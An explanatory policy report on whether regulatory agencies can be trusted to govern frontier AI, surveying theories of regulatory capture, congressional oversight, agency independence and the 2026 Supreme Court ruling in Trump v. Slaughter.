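# Can regulatory agencies be trusted to govern advanced AI in humanity's interest?

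## What it would mean to trust an AI regulator

A regulatory agency is a public body that a legislature or government has empowered to set rules for an industry, inspect it or enforce the law on it. A city health department, for example, sets rules about how cold restaurants must keep their chicken, and nobody may open a restaurant in the city without its licence. Its inspectors visit unannounced to check the temperature. If the chicken is too warm, they can order the kitchen to close until the owner repairs the refrigerator, and an owner who ignores the order pays a fine. Not every agency has all of these powers, and some can only inspect and write reports.

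For several years, politicians, researchers and some AI executives have proposed an agency of this kind for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Depending on the proposal, it would test models before their release, license the companies that build them, order corrections or halt development. Congress has not created one. The American public appears to like the idea. Lawfare reports that 80 percent of US adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if progress slows, though people can want regulation and still suspect that the regulator would favor the companies it oversees.

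### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of the people who rely on an institution, while trustworthiness is a property the institution can have or lack whatever people feel. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has pressed this distinction in public life. Governments do need trust, and *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), from her BBC lectures, takes up Confucius's advice that a ruler who cannot keep weapons, food and trust should give up trust last. But more trust is not always better. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) gives the example of Bernard Madoff, the financier who conned hundreds of people out of billions of dollars over almost two decades. His clients trusted him without good reason. O'Neill's goal is instead "well placed trust and well placed mistrust", which people can reach only by judging an institution on specific matters,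 since a health department may deserve trust about refrigerators but not about wiring.

O'Neill's tests for trustworthiness are honesty, competence, and reliability in both. A regulator also needs authority, because its job is to make others do things. An agency's trustworthiness therefore depends on its aims (whether its leaders and staff try to serve the public), its competence (whether they can tell a dangerous product from a safe one), and its power to act (whether they can make a company comply). The agency has to be reliable in all three, through budget cuts and changes of government.

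A regulator needs good intentions, expertise and legal power, and it can have any two without the third. Suppose a health department's inspectors care about diners and know exactly what is wrong in a filthy kitchen. If the law only lets them send the owner a letter, diners will still get sick. If they can close the kitchen but lack thermometers and training, they will close some clean restaurants and pass some dirty ones. If they have the power, equipment and training but their director hopes for a job with the city's largest restaurant chain, that chain's kitchens will pass even when they are dirty.

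All of these gaps turn up in discussions of AI. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, worry about the aims of evaluators who are paid by the companies they evaluate. They compare this to credit-rating agencies being paid by the issuers of the securities they rated, a model that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. On competence, they report that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, that testers do not report the uncertainty in their results, and that the people able to do the testing increasingly work for private companies. Testers also lack power, since they now see a model only at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. This limits their competence too, because they cannot evaluate what a company declines to show.

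Even with good access, regulators and developers would still argue over what a test means. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that government testers and developers may disagree about how severe a weakness is and how to fix it, and that the current US arrangement gives them at most 30 days to resolve this.

Transparency, as O'Neill and Bardrick describe it, only puts material in the public domain, where readers without time or expertise often cannot assess it. Very few citizens could read the technical results for a frontier model and tell whether the agency had decided correctly. Most people will have to judge an AI regulator on indirect evidence: its legal duties, who funds it, who can dismiss its head, and how similar agencies have behaved.

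### The public interest and humanity's interest

Serving the public means acting in the public interest, which is the welfare of everyone a decision affects rather than that of one group. Hardly anyone objects to this general definition, but experts disagree about which goals it includes. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 and asked what goals would be in the public interest when regulating general-purpose AI models. The experts named 14, including innovation, competitiveness, community empowerment and legal certainty. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Company loyalties cannot explain much of this disagreement, because the researchers contacted nobody then affiliated with a developer of such models.

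These goals conflict in practice. In an August 2026 essay, which TNW's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* quotes, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that a rule delaying new models by even a month would seriously endanger the American lead over China. If an agency held a model back for a month to find out whether it helps people make pathogens, the delay would harm the public by Zuckerberg's reasoning, but someone who puts preventing harm first would see it as the reason to have an agency at all. Better facts would narrow this dispute, though they probably wouldn't end it, and TNW notes that no public analysis weighs the harms of a month's delay against its benefits.

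Humanity's interest is a wider standard than the interest of the citizens a national agency answers to, because it also includes people in other countries and people not yet born. An agency could do everything its own public asks and still fall short of that standard. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that the controls barred foreign nationals from the models even if they lived in the United States, and that Anthropic found the rule so hard to apply that it shut the models down for everybody. This may have made Americans safer, but it may not have been good for the businesses abroad that relied on the models, and foreigners had no vote on it. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an interview on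 the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ball recalled foreign partners' fear that the Americans would turn the models off when they got angry.

Foreign governments also have reason to be wary of a friendlier American regulator. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, also observes that rules on commercial release would not cover a model that a government builds for its own army, though such a model could be a catastrophic risk to people everywhere.

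Future people are harder still to represent, since they cannot vote, sue or respond to a consultation. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about how much weight to give their welfare relative to that of people alive now, and evidence about an agency's conduct will not resolve that disagreement. Someone who gives future people great weight may accept years of delay for a small reduction in the chance of human extinction, while someone thinking of patients who need a new drug this year may not.

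The disagreement has limits, though. On almost any account of the public interest, or of humanity's, an agency should not hide a known danger to spare a company embarrassment. Evidence about regulators is most useful for cases like this, where few people would dispute that the conduct is bad.

### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture is the usual name for a regulator siding with the industry it oversees. People use the term loosely, but Wei and colleagues define it as a policy outcome that both goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers.

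Influence alone is therefore not capture. If a company's engineers show an agency that one of its tests misses a dangerous behaviour, and the agency improves the test, industry has influenced policy and the public is better off. Wei and colleagues regard some participation of this sort as inevitable and desirable, especially in AI, where so much of the expertise sits inside companies. Failure alone is not capture either. An agency that clears a harmful model because it had four testers and needed forty has failed, but the cause is its budget. (If the industry lobbied to keep the budget small, the answer changes.)

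The definition is clear enough but hard to apply. The first part depends on what counts as the public interest, which is disputed. The second part requires evidence of cause. A company may lobby hard for a weak rule that officials would have adopted anyway, and records of meetings and campaign donations do not show what would have happened if there had been none. Accusations of capture also come from interested parties, and Wei and colleagues doubt that all of them are sincere, particularly when a company alleges capture over a rule that would cost it money.

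Many commentators on AI use "capture" only for cases in which large firms back strict rules to shut out newcomers. The two-part definition also covers firms that lobby for weak rules or none, and scholars have built several models of how each kind comes about. The definition does not cover political capture, a different danger in which officeholders bend an agency to their private or partisan ends. An agency free of industry influence could still suffer badly from political capture.

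### Four positions on an AI agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue for a strong agency in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They want Congress to create a new expert body to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection, because laws written for other industries leave gaps that grow with each new technology. They think self-regulation is not an adequate replacement. Its supporters' favourite model is FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, but FINRA works only because federal securities law and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, back it.

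Others expect an agency to protect the companies already on top. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, holds that leading AI firms often write the rules that bind them. The institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* attributes this to anxious lawmakers who lack expertise and turn for help to the firms they mean to regulate. A large company can then survive rules that would put a small rival out of business.

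A third group fears an agency too weak to stand up to the companies. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) ask policymakers and the public to treat capture by large AI firms and governments together as an emergency. Much of the current worry is about an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has complained that FINRA favours the brokerages that fund it, and that a former FINRA enforcement chief said some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio objects that the AI version would start as voluntary, and wants a precise timetable for making it compulsory.

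People who agree on little else share the fear that an agency will become a tool of the government. Londoño predicts that officials with power to clear models would punish companies they dislike, a special danger when the product generates speech. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the progressive Center for American Progress, Adam Conner imagines a president who gives one party early access to a new model before an election, or who holds up one company's model and clears one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) likens limits on public access to AI models to the export controls on encryption software that it fought in the 1990s. Ball, who now works at OpenAI, also argues against a government monopoly on frontier AI.

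One person can hold several of these views. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2023), in *Controlling AI*, called for an approval process for any AI that companies deploy at large scale, but also feared rules that "entrench the incumbents, whilst doing too little for humanity". The second and third fears can come true together, since a licence might cost too much for a start-up and still include no test that a large company would struggle to pass. But a remedy for one fear can worsen another. Keeping an agency away from industry also keeps it away from the people who understand the models, and protecting it from a president's control may also make it less accountable to voters.

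### Who decides without an agency

Doubts about an agency are not enough to decide whether to have one, because without one, someone else would still make decisions about frontier models. That could be the company that built the model, a court ruling after harm has occurred, or people with direct access to the president.

The United States had a good deal of the last kind in 2026. In May the White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that claimed no mandatory authority over them. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how a few last-minute calls stopped the signing. The president signed an order on 2 June, with a clause that disclaimed any compulsory licensing of new models. Ten days later the government imposed the export controls on Anthropic, which the company got lifted through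 private talks. By August the administration had reportedly completed a framework for "voluntary" review and declined to publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for the text (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

*Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2025) gives this style of government its name. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, legal scholars Meyer and Sitaraman consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency work.

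A proposed agency should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide, and it could do better or worse than they would. An agency has legal force and tends to last. If it is captured, its approval may reassure people who should have stayed worried. But Londoño, who considers approval on the model of the US Food and Drug Administration "deeply flawed" and wrong for AI, still finds the informal system of 2026 "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". A licensing agency would at least have to give public reasons, and a company could appeal.

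## Theories of whom regulators serve

Requiring an agency to explain its decisions publicly would not by itself stop it from favouring the companies it licenses, since officials can find a respectable reason for most decisions. Economists and political scientists have therefore asked what regulators want and who can influence them. Their answers lead to quite different expectations of how an AI agency would behave.

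### Correcting market failures

According to the public interest theory, governments regulate to correct market failures, cases where free buying and selling leaves the public worse off than it could be. A factory saves money by dumping waste in a river, and people downstream fall ill. A company that owns a town's only water main can charge almost anything. A good rule could help in both cases, and the theory assumes that officials will write and enforce it because they want to serve the public. Laffont and Tirole (1988) observed in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* that almost all theoretical work on regulating natural monopolies had treated agencies as benevolent. A benevolent agency could still make honest mistakes for lack of information.

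*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) lists safety, discrimination and national security among the areas where market incentives in AI may not account for harm to society. If a criminal uses a model to make a pathogen, most of the victims will have had no dealings with the model's developer, whose profits may not reflect the harm they suffered.

The weak point of public interest theory is its assumption that officials will act in the public interest. A market failure shows that some rule could help, but it doesn't give officials a reason to choose that rule over one that pleases a donor. Evidence against the assumption began to build up in the 1960s, when the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland found that regulation did little to control utility prices. The theory is still a useful standard for judging agencies, even for someone who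 doubts that it predicts what agencies do.

### Five firms against 300 million people

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why a small group can defeat a much larger one. Suppose a rule would give five firms a total of $1 billion and cost 300 million people the same amount. Each firm would gain $200 million, and each person would lose about $3.30. If $20 million of lobbying raises the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points, a firm that spends that much breaks even on average. For a citizen, reading the rule for an afternoon takes time worth more than $3.30, and one letter of protest will almost certainly change nothing.

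If each citizen gave ten cents, they would raise $30 million. But citizens benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they paid for it, so most will leave the paying to others. The firms are tempted to do the same, but there are only five of them, so the others will notice if one doesn't pay. Each firm also has enough at stake to lobby alone.

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry obtains regulation from a political party in exchange for votes and money, and that regulation is as a rule "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. An industry may want subsidies, limits on new competitors, help against rival products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), or official prices that stop its members from undercutting one another.

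A cash subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, so it is worth less to an industry than it appears. Stigler used this to explain why American oil refiners had import quotas instead of a subsidy. The quotas cost the public about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Refiners would have gained as much from $2.5 billion in cash if they had not had to share it with every new entrant. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let in a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Critics of AI licensing often rely on Stigler's argument.

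Stigler's main statistical example was state limits on truck weight. In the early 1930s, American railroads were losing short-distance freight to trucks, and every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Stigler found looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, and in states where the average rail journey was long, which made trucks less of a threat to the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

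These patterns look like the work of railroad lobbyists, but Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, report another possible explanation for the national one, from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. States with long rail journeys may be thinly populated, so heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. A legislature that cared only about safety could have produced the same figures. Safety explains the Texas rule less well, since stopping at a second station doesn't make a truck more dangerous.

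Stigler accepted that industries sometimes lose and that politics does not always favour the largest firms. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. But he did not foresee that in the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States would deregulate airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, removing the barriers to entry that he thought industries prized. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that the consumer and environmental movements also won extensive new regulation that industry had opposed.

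### A regulator who needs both sides

Some rules were hard to explain with Stigler's theory even before deregulation. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* gives the example of electric utilities that had to charge every customer the same rate, whether the customer lived beside the grid or 500 miles away. It is hard to see what the utilities gained from this. In 1976, the economist Sam Peltzman presented a more general theory, in which a regulator seeks political support from consumers as well as from the industry. Such a regulator might well want the support of remote customers.

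A small model, much simpler than Peltzman's own, shows how this works. One firm sells a product that costs nothing to make. At price p, between 0 and 1, it sells the quantity 1−p, so its profit is p(1−p). Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, is (1−p)²/2. The regulator chooses the price that maximises

a × p(1−p) + (1−p)²/2

where a is the weight on the firm's profit compared with the consumers' gain. Setting the derivative to zero gives a(1−2p) = 1−p, and so p = (a−1)/(2a−1) for any a of at least 1.

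| Weight on profit (a) | Price | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1.1 | 0.083 | 0.076 | 0.420 | 0.497 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.444 | 0.247 | 0.154 | 0.401 |
| Unregulated monopoly | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

A regulator who gives buyers and the firm equal weight sets the price at cost, as in the public interest theory. If the regulator gives the firm 1.1 times as much weight as buyers, the firm earns almost a third of a monopolist's profit, while total welfare falls by less than 1 percent, because a small price rise above cost drives few buyers away and mostly moves money from them to the firm. Near the monopoly price, a further rise adds hardly any profit but still hurts buyers, so even a heavily biased regulator keeps the price below the monopoly level.

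Influence is therefore a matter of degree, and asking whether an agency is captured or not may be the wrong question. An AI agency could insist on the tests that worry the public most and waive others that developers find expensive. Even a biased regulator can be better than none. In the table, buyers do better under a regulator with a weight of 5 than under an unregulated monopoly, but they would do better with no regulator if competition would have pushed the price down to cost. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) comes to a similar view of regulation in general, that it is worse than the problem it is meant to fix in some cases but not all.

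This theory is hard to test because nobody can observe the weight directly. If an economist infers the weight from the price and then uses it to explain the price, the theory will fit almost any outcome. A test needs a separate measure of political strength, such as the growth of a consumer organisation, that could turn out to be unrelated to the price.

### Paying an agency to tell the truth

Stigler said little about the difference between legislators, who make the law, and the officials who carry it out. Laffont and Tirole's model, published in its final form in 1991, separates them into Congress and an agency, which regulate a firm. The firm's costs are either high or low, and only the firm knows which. Congress has to offer terms that even a high-cost firm could accept, so a low-cost firm keeps the difference. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof of the true costs. It can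 show the proof to Congress or say that it found nothing, but it cannot forge proof.

A low-cost firm would reward the agency for hiding its true costs from Congress, while a high-cost firm is happy for Congress to learn them. Laffont and Tirole note that cash bribes are uncommon and that the hope of a later job in the industry is a more widespread inducement. The movement of staff between agencies and the industries they regulate is known as the revolving door. A firm can also offer friendship, or refrain from criticising the agency in public. Such favours usually cost the firm more than they are worth to the official.

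Suppose a firm gains $100 million if agency officials hide its low costs from Congress, but must spend $4 for every $1 of benefit to them. It can then offer them at most $25 million in benefits, so Congress can prevent the deal by paying the agency $25 million for proof of low costs. Congress could also reimburse more of the firm's actual costs. Hiding them might then be worth only $40 million to the firm, and a $10 million reward would be enough. But a firm that gets its costs back has less reason to keep them down, so Congress would also pay for some waste.

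This makes it hard to judge an agency from outside, because where prevention works, observers find no bribes, only rules that look wasteful. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), a background paper for Tirole's Nobel prize, argues that weak incentives to cut costs may be a sensible response to the threat of capture rather than a sign of bad design. Laffont and Tirole also concluded that an interest group has more power when it gains from keeping Congress ignorant, because the agency can help it only by hiding information.

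The argument also applies to safety tests, where an agency might hide a dangerous result rather than evidence of low costs. An agency captured by a developer would report that it found nothing, but so would an honest agency that the developer had denied access to the evidence. Developers can deny American testers this access under today's voluntary arrangements. Rewarding agencies for reporting dangerous results might solve the problem of capture, but solving the problem of access requires a legal right to the evidence.

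Laffont and Tirole admitted that assuming Congress wants only the public good was "clearly an oversimplification". They also assumed that officials are selfish, but in a 2004 paper with Eric Maskin, Tirole supposed that officials want to make good decisions and leave a legacy too. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, a selfish official needs tight control or strong incentives and a public-spirited one should have wide discretion, but the public often cannot tell which kind it has.

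### Who pays, who gains and who joins them

Olson's argument covers rules with a few winners and many losers, which is one of four cases that the political scientist James Q. Wilson described in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated on a few people or spread over many. When a few gain and many pay, as with the protection of airlines from new rivals, he called the result client politics, and this is where he expected industry to do best. When many gain and a few pay, he called it entrepreneurial politics, because someone has to rouse a public that would otherwise not act. The usual example is Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars in the 1960s. In interest-group politics, costs and benefits are both concentrated, so both sides have a lot to lose, as when railroads and truckers fought over freight. Majoritarian politics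 covers programmes like Social Security, where nearly everyone pays and nearly everyone expects to benefit.

Compulsory safety tests for frontier AI would put most of the cost on a handful of developers and spread the benefit over everybody, like the car safety laws Nader campaigned for. On Wilson's account, a law like this can pass after a scandal or an effective campaign. Keeping it strong may be harder, because the campaigners move on to other causes while the developers' lawyers keep attending hearings. In 1955, the political scientist Marver Bernstein described how agencies start out zealous and grow closer to the industries they regulate as they age.

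One law can mix these patterns, however. If the tests cost several million dollars in fees, they also keep out start-ups, and the largest developers may come to support the law. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle named such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists made the public case, and politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality. In 2014 liquor stores in parts of Arkansas where alcohol was legal joined church leaders in opposing its legalisation in the rest of the state.

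The phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" is popular, but nobody has tested it systematically as a theory of which rules pass. It is also easy to misuse, because a rule can be good even if someone profits from it, as makers of smoke alarms do from fire codes. It helps to ask whether a different rule would have achieved the Baptists' aim without enriching the bootleggers. A tax on Sunday drinks, for example, could have reduced drinking as much as a ban and given bootleggers no profit. Someone suspicious of an AI licensing law could similarly check whether its fee is much higher than the cost of running the tests.

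### Capture without a bargain

The law scholar James Kwak thought that theories in which influence requires an exchange missed much of what went wrong with American bank regulators before the 2008 financial crisis. In his account of cultural capture, officials sincerely adopt an industry's view of the world. They are more easily persuaded by people they see as part of their own group, people whose success or intelligence they admire, and people they know socially. A bank regulator who studied with bankers, respects them and dines with them may come to think that what is good for banks is good for the country, without being offered a job.

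This could plausibly happen in AI, where the people who can test a model and the people who build it often come from the same university departments. Carvão and colleagues also say that capture need not involve corruption and often works through unequal expertise and the power to set the agenda. The remedies from Laffont and Tirole's model would do little here, because an official who believes a result is harmless is not hiding anything, and a reward for reporting danger would have no effect. Hiring people from other backgrounds, or giving outside critics a formal role, seems more promising.

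Officials may sincerely share the industry's view because they socialize with people who work in it, or because the view is correct. To show cultural capture, a researcher would therefore need evidence that officials weighed the same argument differently depending on who made it.

### Agencies with a reputation to protect

Carpenter, who questioned Stigler's reading of the truck data, argues in his books on American bureaucracy that an agency may resist industry less out of virtue than to protect its reputation. By reputation he means what various audiences, including courts, scientists, legislators, journalists and the industry itself, believe about the agency's competence, honesty and purpose. Judges defer to an agency with a good reputation, legislators hesitate to cut its budget, and companies comply without a fight.

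An agency that approves a product which then kills people may lose its reputation within a week, so it has a selfish reason to refuse a powerful company. Carpenter's main case is the US Food and Drug Administration, whose record is discussed later in this report. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator known for technical skill might stand up to developers far richer than itself, because approving a model that then caused a disaster would ruin that reputation.

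But an agency can protect its reputation without serving the public. If it holds back a product that would have saved lives, the people who die as a result seldom know it, and the agency's reputation may not suffer. It might also conceal its mistakes or neglect dangers that journalists don't cover. If a new AI agency's budget and survival depend mostly on the goodwill of the president or a few large companies, protecting its reputation could mean pleasing them. The theory makes a real prediction only if it specifies in advance which audience matters most to the agency.

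### Telling the theories apart

Suppose an AI agency drops a safety test that the largest developers dislike. All of these theories could explain the decision, so choosing between them would require other evidence. If outside experts had shown that the test missed the danger, and the agency replaced it with a better one for every company, the public interest theory fits well. If the agency kept all the requirements that only a start-up would struggle to meet, Stigler's account looks more likely. Peltzman's account predicts a compromise in which the agency adopts a weaker test, then tightens it once the public has organised, even if the danger has not changed.

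Laffont and Tirole's theory gives a reason to search the agency's files, which might contain alarming results that never reached Congress. If Kwak is right, there may be no such results to find, and officials will defend the decision in private with the same arguments they use in public. Under Carpenter's theory, an agency would be much less likely to drop a test that newspapers were following than an obscure one.

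More than one theory can be true of the same agency, and as the truck limits showed, a single pattern in the data can fit two of them. Looking at what happens after a change is often more informative, and many of the statistical studies discussed later do this. If an agency becomes stricter once a new law bars its officials from working for AI developers for five years after they leave, the hope of such jobs was probably part of the problem. If it stays as lenient as before, shared beliefs or a lack of information become more likely explanations.

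## Who controls the regulators: voters, presidents, legislatures and courts

A ban on taking industry jobs would not stop an agency head from dropping a safety test to please the president. Someone outside the agency would have to notice and be able to intervene. In a democracy the public is supposed to have that power, but it exercises it through a series of other people.

### From a vote to a decision

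In 1789 James Madison told the first Congress that officers of every rank should depend on the president, and the president on the community. He called this the "chain of dependence", and it reappears in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the most important recent American ruling on who controls regulators. Political scientists describe such relationships as delegation, in which one person asks another to act on their behalf. The second person usually knows more about the work and has aims of their own.

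Suppose most voters want no company to release a model that helps people make pathogens. Each voter has only one vote for president and must also weigh taxes, immigration and every other issue, so a candidate they distrust on AI can easily win. When Congress then writes a law, members who cannot agree on how much danger is too much may settle on a phrase like "unreasonable risk" and leave the agency to define it. Members also need campaign money. In Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), the outgoing Republican representative Thomas Massie complains that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. He doubts that Congress "will ever bite the hand that feeds it".

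The president nominates the agency's head and the Senate confirms the choice, but both may care more about the nominee's loyalty than about the risk from pathogens. The head relies on staff who understand the tests better than any political appointee, and those staff need the company's permission to examine the model.

William Humphrey's career shows that politics can influence who is appointed to an agency even when the law limits political dismissals. In 1925 Humphrey, a former congressman who had lost a race for the Senate, joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in *Slaughter* that Humphrey's main qualification seems to have been loyalty to the Republican Party, perhaps along with close connections to lumber companies that the FTC had recently investigated. President Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat, wanted someone more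 sympathetic and fired Humphrey in 1933. To keep politics out of the FTC, the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt alleged none of these.

It is hard to say exactly where political capture begins, because elected officials are supposed to influence policy. A president who campaigned on lighter AI rules and then appoints someone to write them is doing what voters asked. If the same president has the agency delay one company's model because its chief executive criticised the White House, that is political capture. The two can look alike from outside, since an official who resists either one may lose the job.

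### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) divides the ways Congress checks on agencies into police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, members of Congress and their staff look for problems themselves by reading documents, holding hearings and examining a sample of an agency's decisions. A fire alarm is a set of rules that lets other people complain. Congress might require an agency to publish its plans, accept comments and defend itself in court, and then wait for a company or a campaign group to object.

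Scholars had seen few patrols and concluded that Congress neglected oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress sensibly preferred alarms. Patrols take up time on decisions nobody objects to and miss many bad ones. If an agency makes 200 decisions a year, ten of them bad, and a committee examines 20 at random, it will find one bad decision on average and has about a one in three chance of finding none. With alarms, people who already have a reason to care do the searching, and members of Congress can take credit for helping them.

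Later work suggests that Congress also patrols more than it appeared to. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) counted a wider range of activities as oversight and found that congressional oversight of the executive branch is more frequent and varied than scholars had thought. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, concludes that Congress is poorly designed for oversight but still has a significant effect on agencies through it. That effect is not necessarily good, because a committee can also press an agency to go easy on a donor.

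If Congress relied on fire alarms to oversee an AI agency, it would hear mostly that the agency was too strict. A developer whose model is wrongly blocked knows at once and has lawyers ready to complain. When the agency wrongly approves a model, the people in danger usually don't know, because the test results are confidential. The public is also harder to organise than a single developer, as Olson's argument implies. Staff who can report concerns safely, and outside researchers with access to the results, could alert Congress when the agency is too lenient.

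Fire-alarm oversight also tends to begin after the harm has started. That is tolerable for a misleading advertisement, which the company can withdraw, but much less so for a model whose first serious misuse might kill thousands of people. Such cases strengthen the argument for police-patrol oversight and for giving legislators their own technical staff. Newsweek reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee on AI safety modelled on the one Congress set up in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology.

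Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe a long disagreement over whether oversight is enough for legislators to control agencies. Some scholars assume that agency experts will use their knowledge to mislead legislators, so delegating a decision amounts to giving it up. Others assume that oversight prevents this. The answer probably varies by decision, depending on whether anyone independent of the agency can check what it tells Congress.

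### The case for an independent agency

Many governments deliberately limit the control that politicians have over the regulators they appoint. They may give an agency's leaders long terms or removal protection, which allows dismissal only for stated causes.

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone explained this mainly as a way to make promises believable. A government might sincerely promise to test every frontier model for a month, then be tempted to waive the test when a foreign rival announces a release or an election approaches. Developers can foresee this, so they have less reason to prepare for the test. They are more likely to take the promise seriously if the decision belongs to someone the government cannot easily dismiss.

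Independence may also help an agency keep experts, who can spend years learning a difficult job without being replaced after each election. It makes an agency harder to use against political opponents, which matters a great deal when the agency can decide whether a company may sell its main product.

One objection is that nobody elected these experts, and few decisions about AI are purely technical. Experts named 14 different goals to Wei and colleagues, which suggests how much of the work involves choosing between goals. A scientist can estimate how much a model would help someone make a pathogen, but has no special authority to decide how much medical progress to give up to reduce that danger. Officials who are independent of politicians can also still be influenced by industry. For example, an official with a secure seven-year term can hope for a job with an AI developer afterward.

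Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* gives an example of what critics of independent agencies fear. One such agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, pursued Leachco, a small Oklahoma company, for four years over an alleged product hazard. An administrative judge sided with the company after a full trial. The commission eventually dropped the case, but first vacated the ruling so that other companies could not rely on it. The foundation opposes independent agencies and chose the case to make its point, but the conduct it describes is a fair reason to want someone with authority over the commissioners.

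In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that legislators should insulate an agency from political control only if they can state its goal clearly, the public's preferences about that goal are reasonably settled, politicians have real trouble keeping their promises, and there is good reason to think the agency's tools will work. He also thinks legislators should keep for themselves large choices about values or about who gains and who loses.

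AI meets some of these conditions. The temptation to waive a test is real, but the public has not settled how fast AI should advance, and the science of testing models is immature. Tucker's principles therefore seem to favour independence for a narrow task, such as measuring whether a model exceeds a danger level that Congress has set. They give little support to an independent body that decides the pace of AI development.

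### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In the United States, the Supreme Court has now taken most of this choice away from Congress. But in 1935, it upheld Congress's power to protect regulators. Humphrey had died before the dispute over his firing was settled, and the Court ruled for his estate in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, holding unanimously that Congress could protect FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause. Congress then created dozens of similar agencies, usually with several commissioners from both parties.

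In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases under them and sues companies. Roberts considered all of this executive power, so the officials who use it must answer to the president, who cannot control people he cannot dismiss. Roberts argued that when one person holds this power, the people know whom to blame "and whom to fire". He also denied that independent agencies escape politics, arguing that agencies a president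 cannot direct tend to become more obedient to Congress, which controls their budgets and powers.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, agreed that accountability to the president is valuable but considered it one of several values, including stability, expertise and impartiality, that Congress and presidents had balanced by agreement for more than a century. She warned that without removal protection, a president could turn an agency against enemies and use it to grant favours to allies. Other safeguards, such as laws that reserve seats for both parties, also fail without this protection because a president can fire every member from the opposing party. When the Court ruled, only two of the FTC's five seats were filled.

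Sotomayor added that presidents already had plenty of influence. They usually choose an agency's chair and can shape its budget, and the FTC's priorities had changed with each recent administration. Her point is a good answer to the claim that independent agencies were out of control, but it also suggests that removal protection insulated them less than its defenders hoped. That protection probably mattered most to an individual official who wanted to refuse an improper order.

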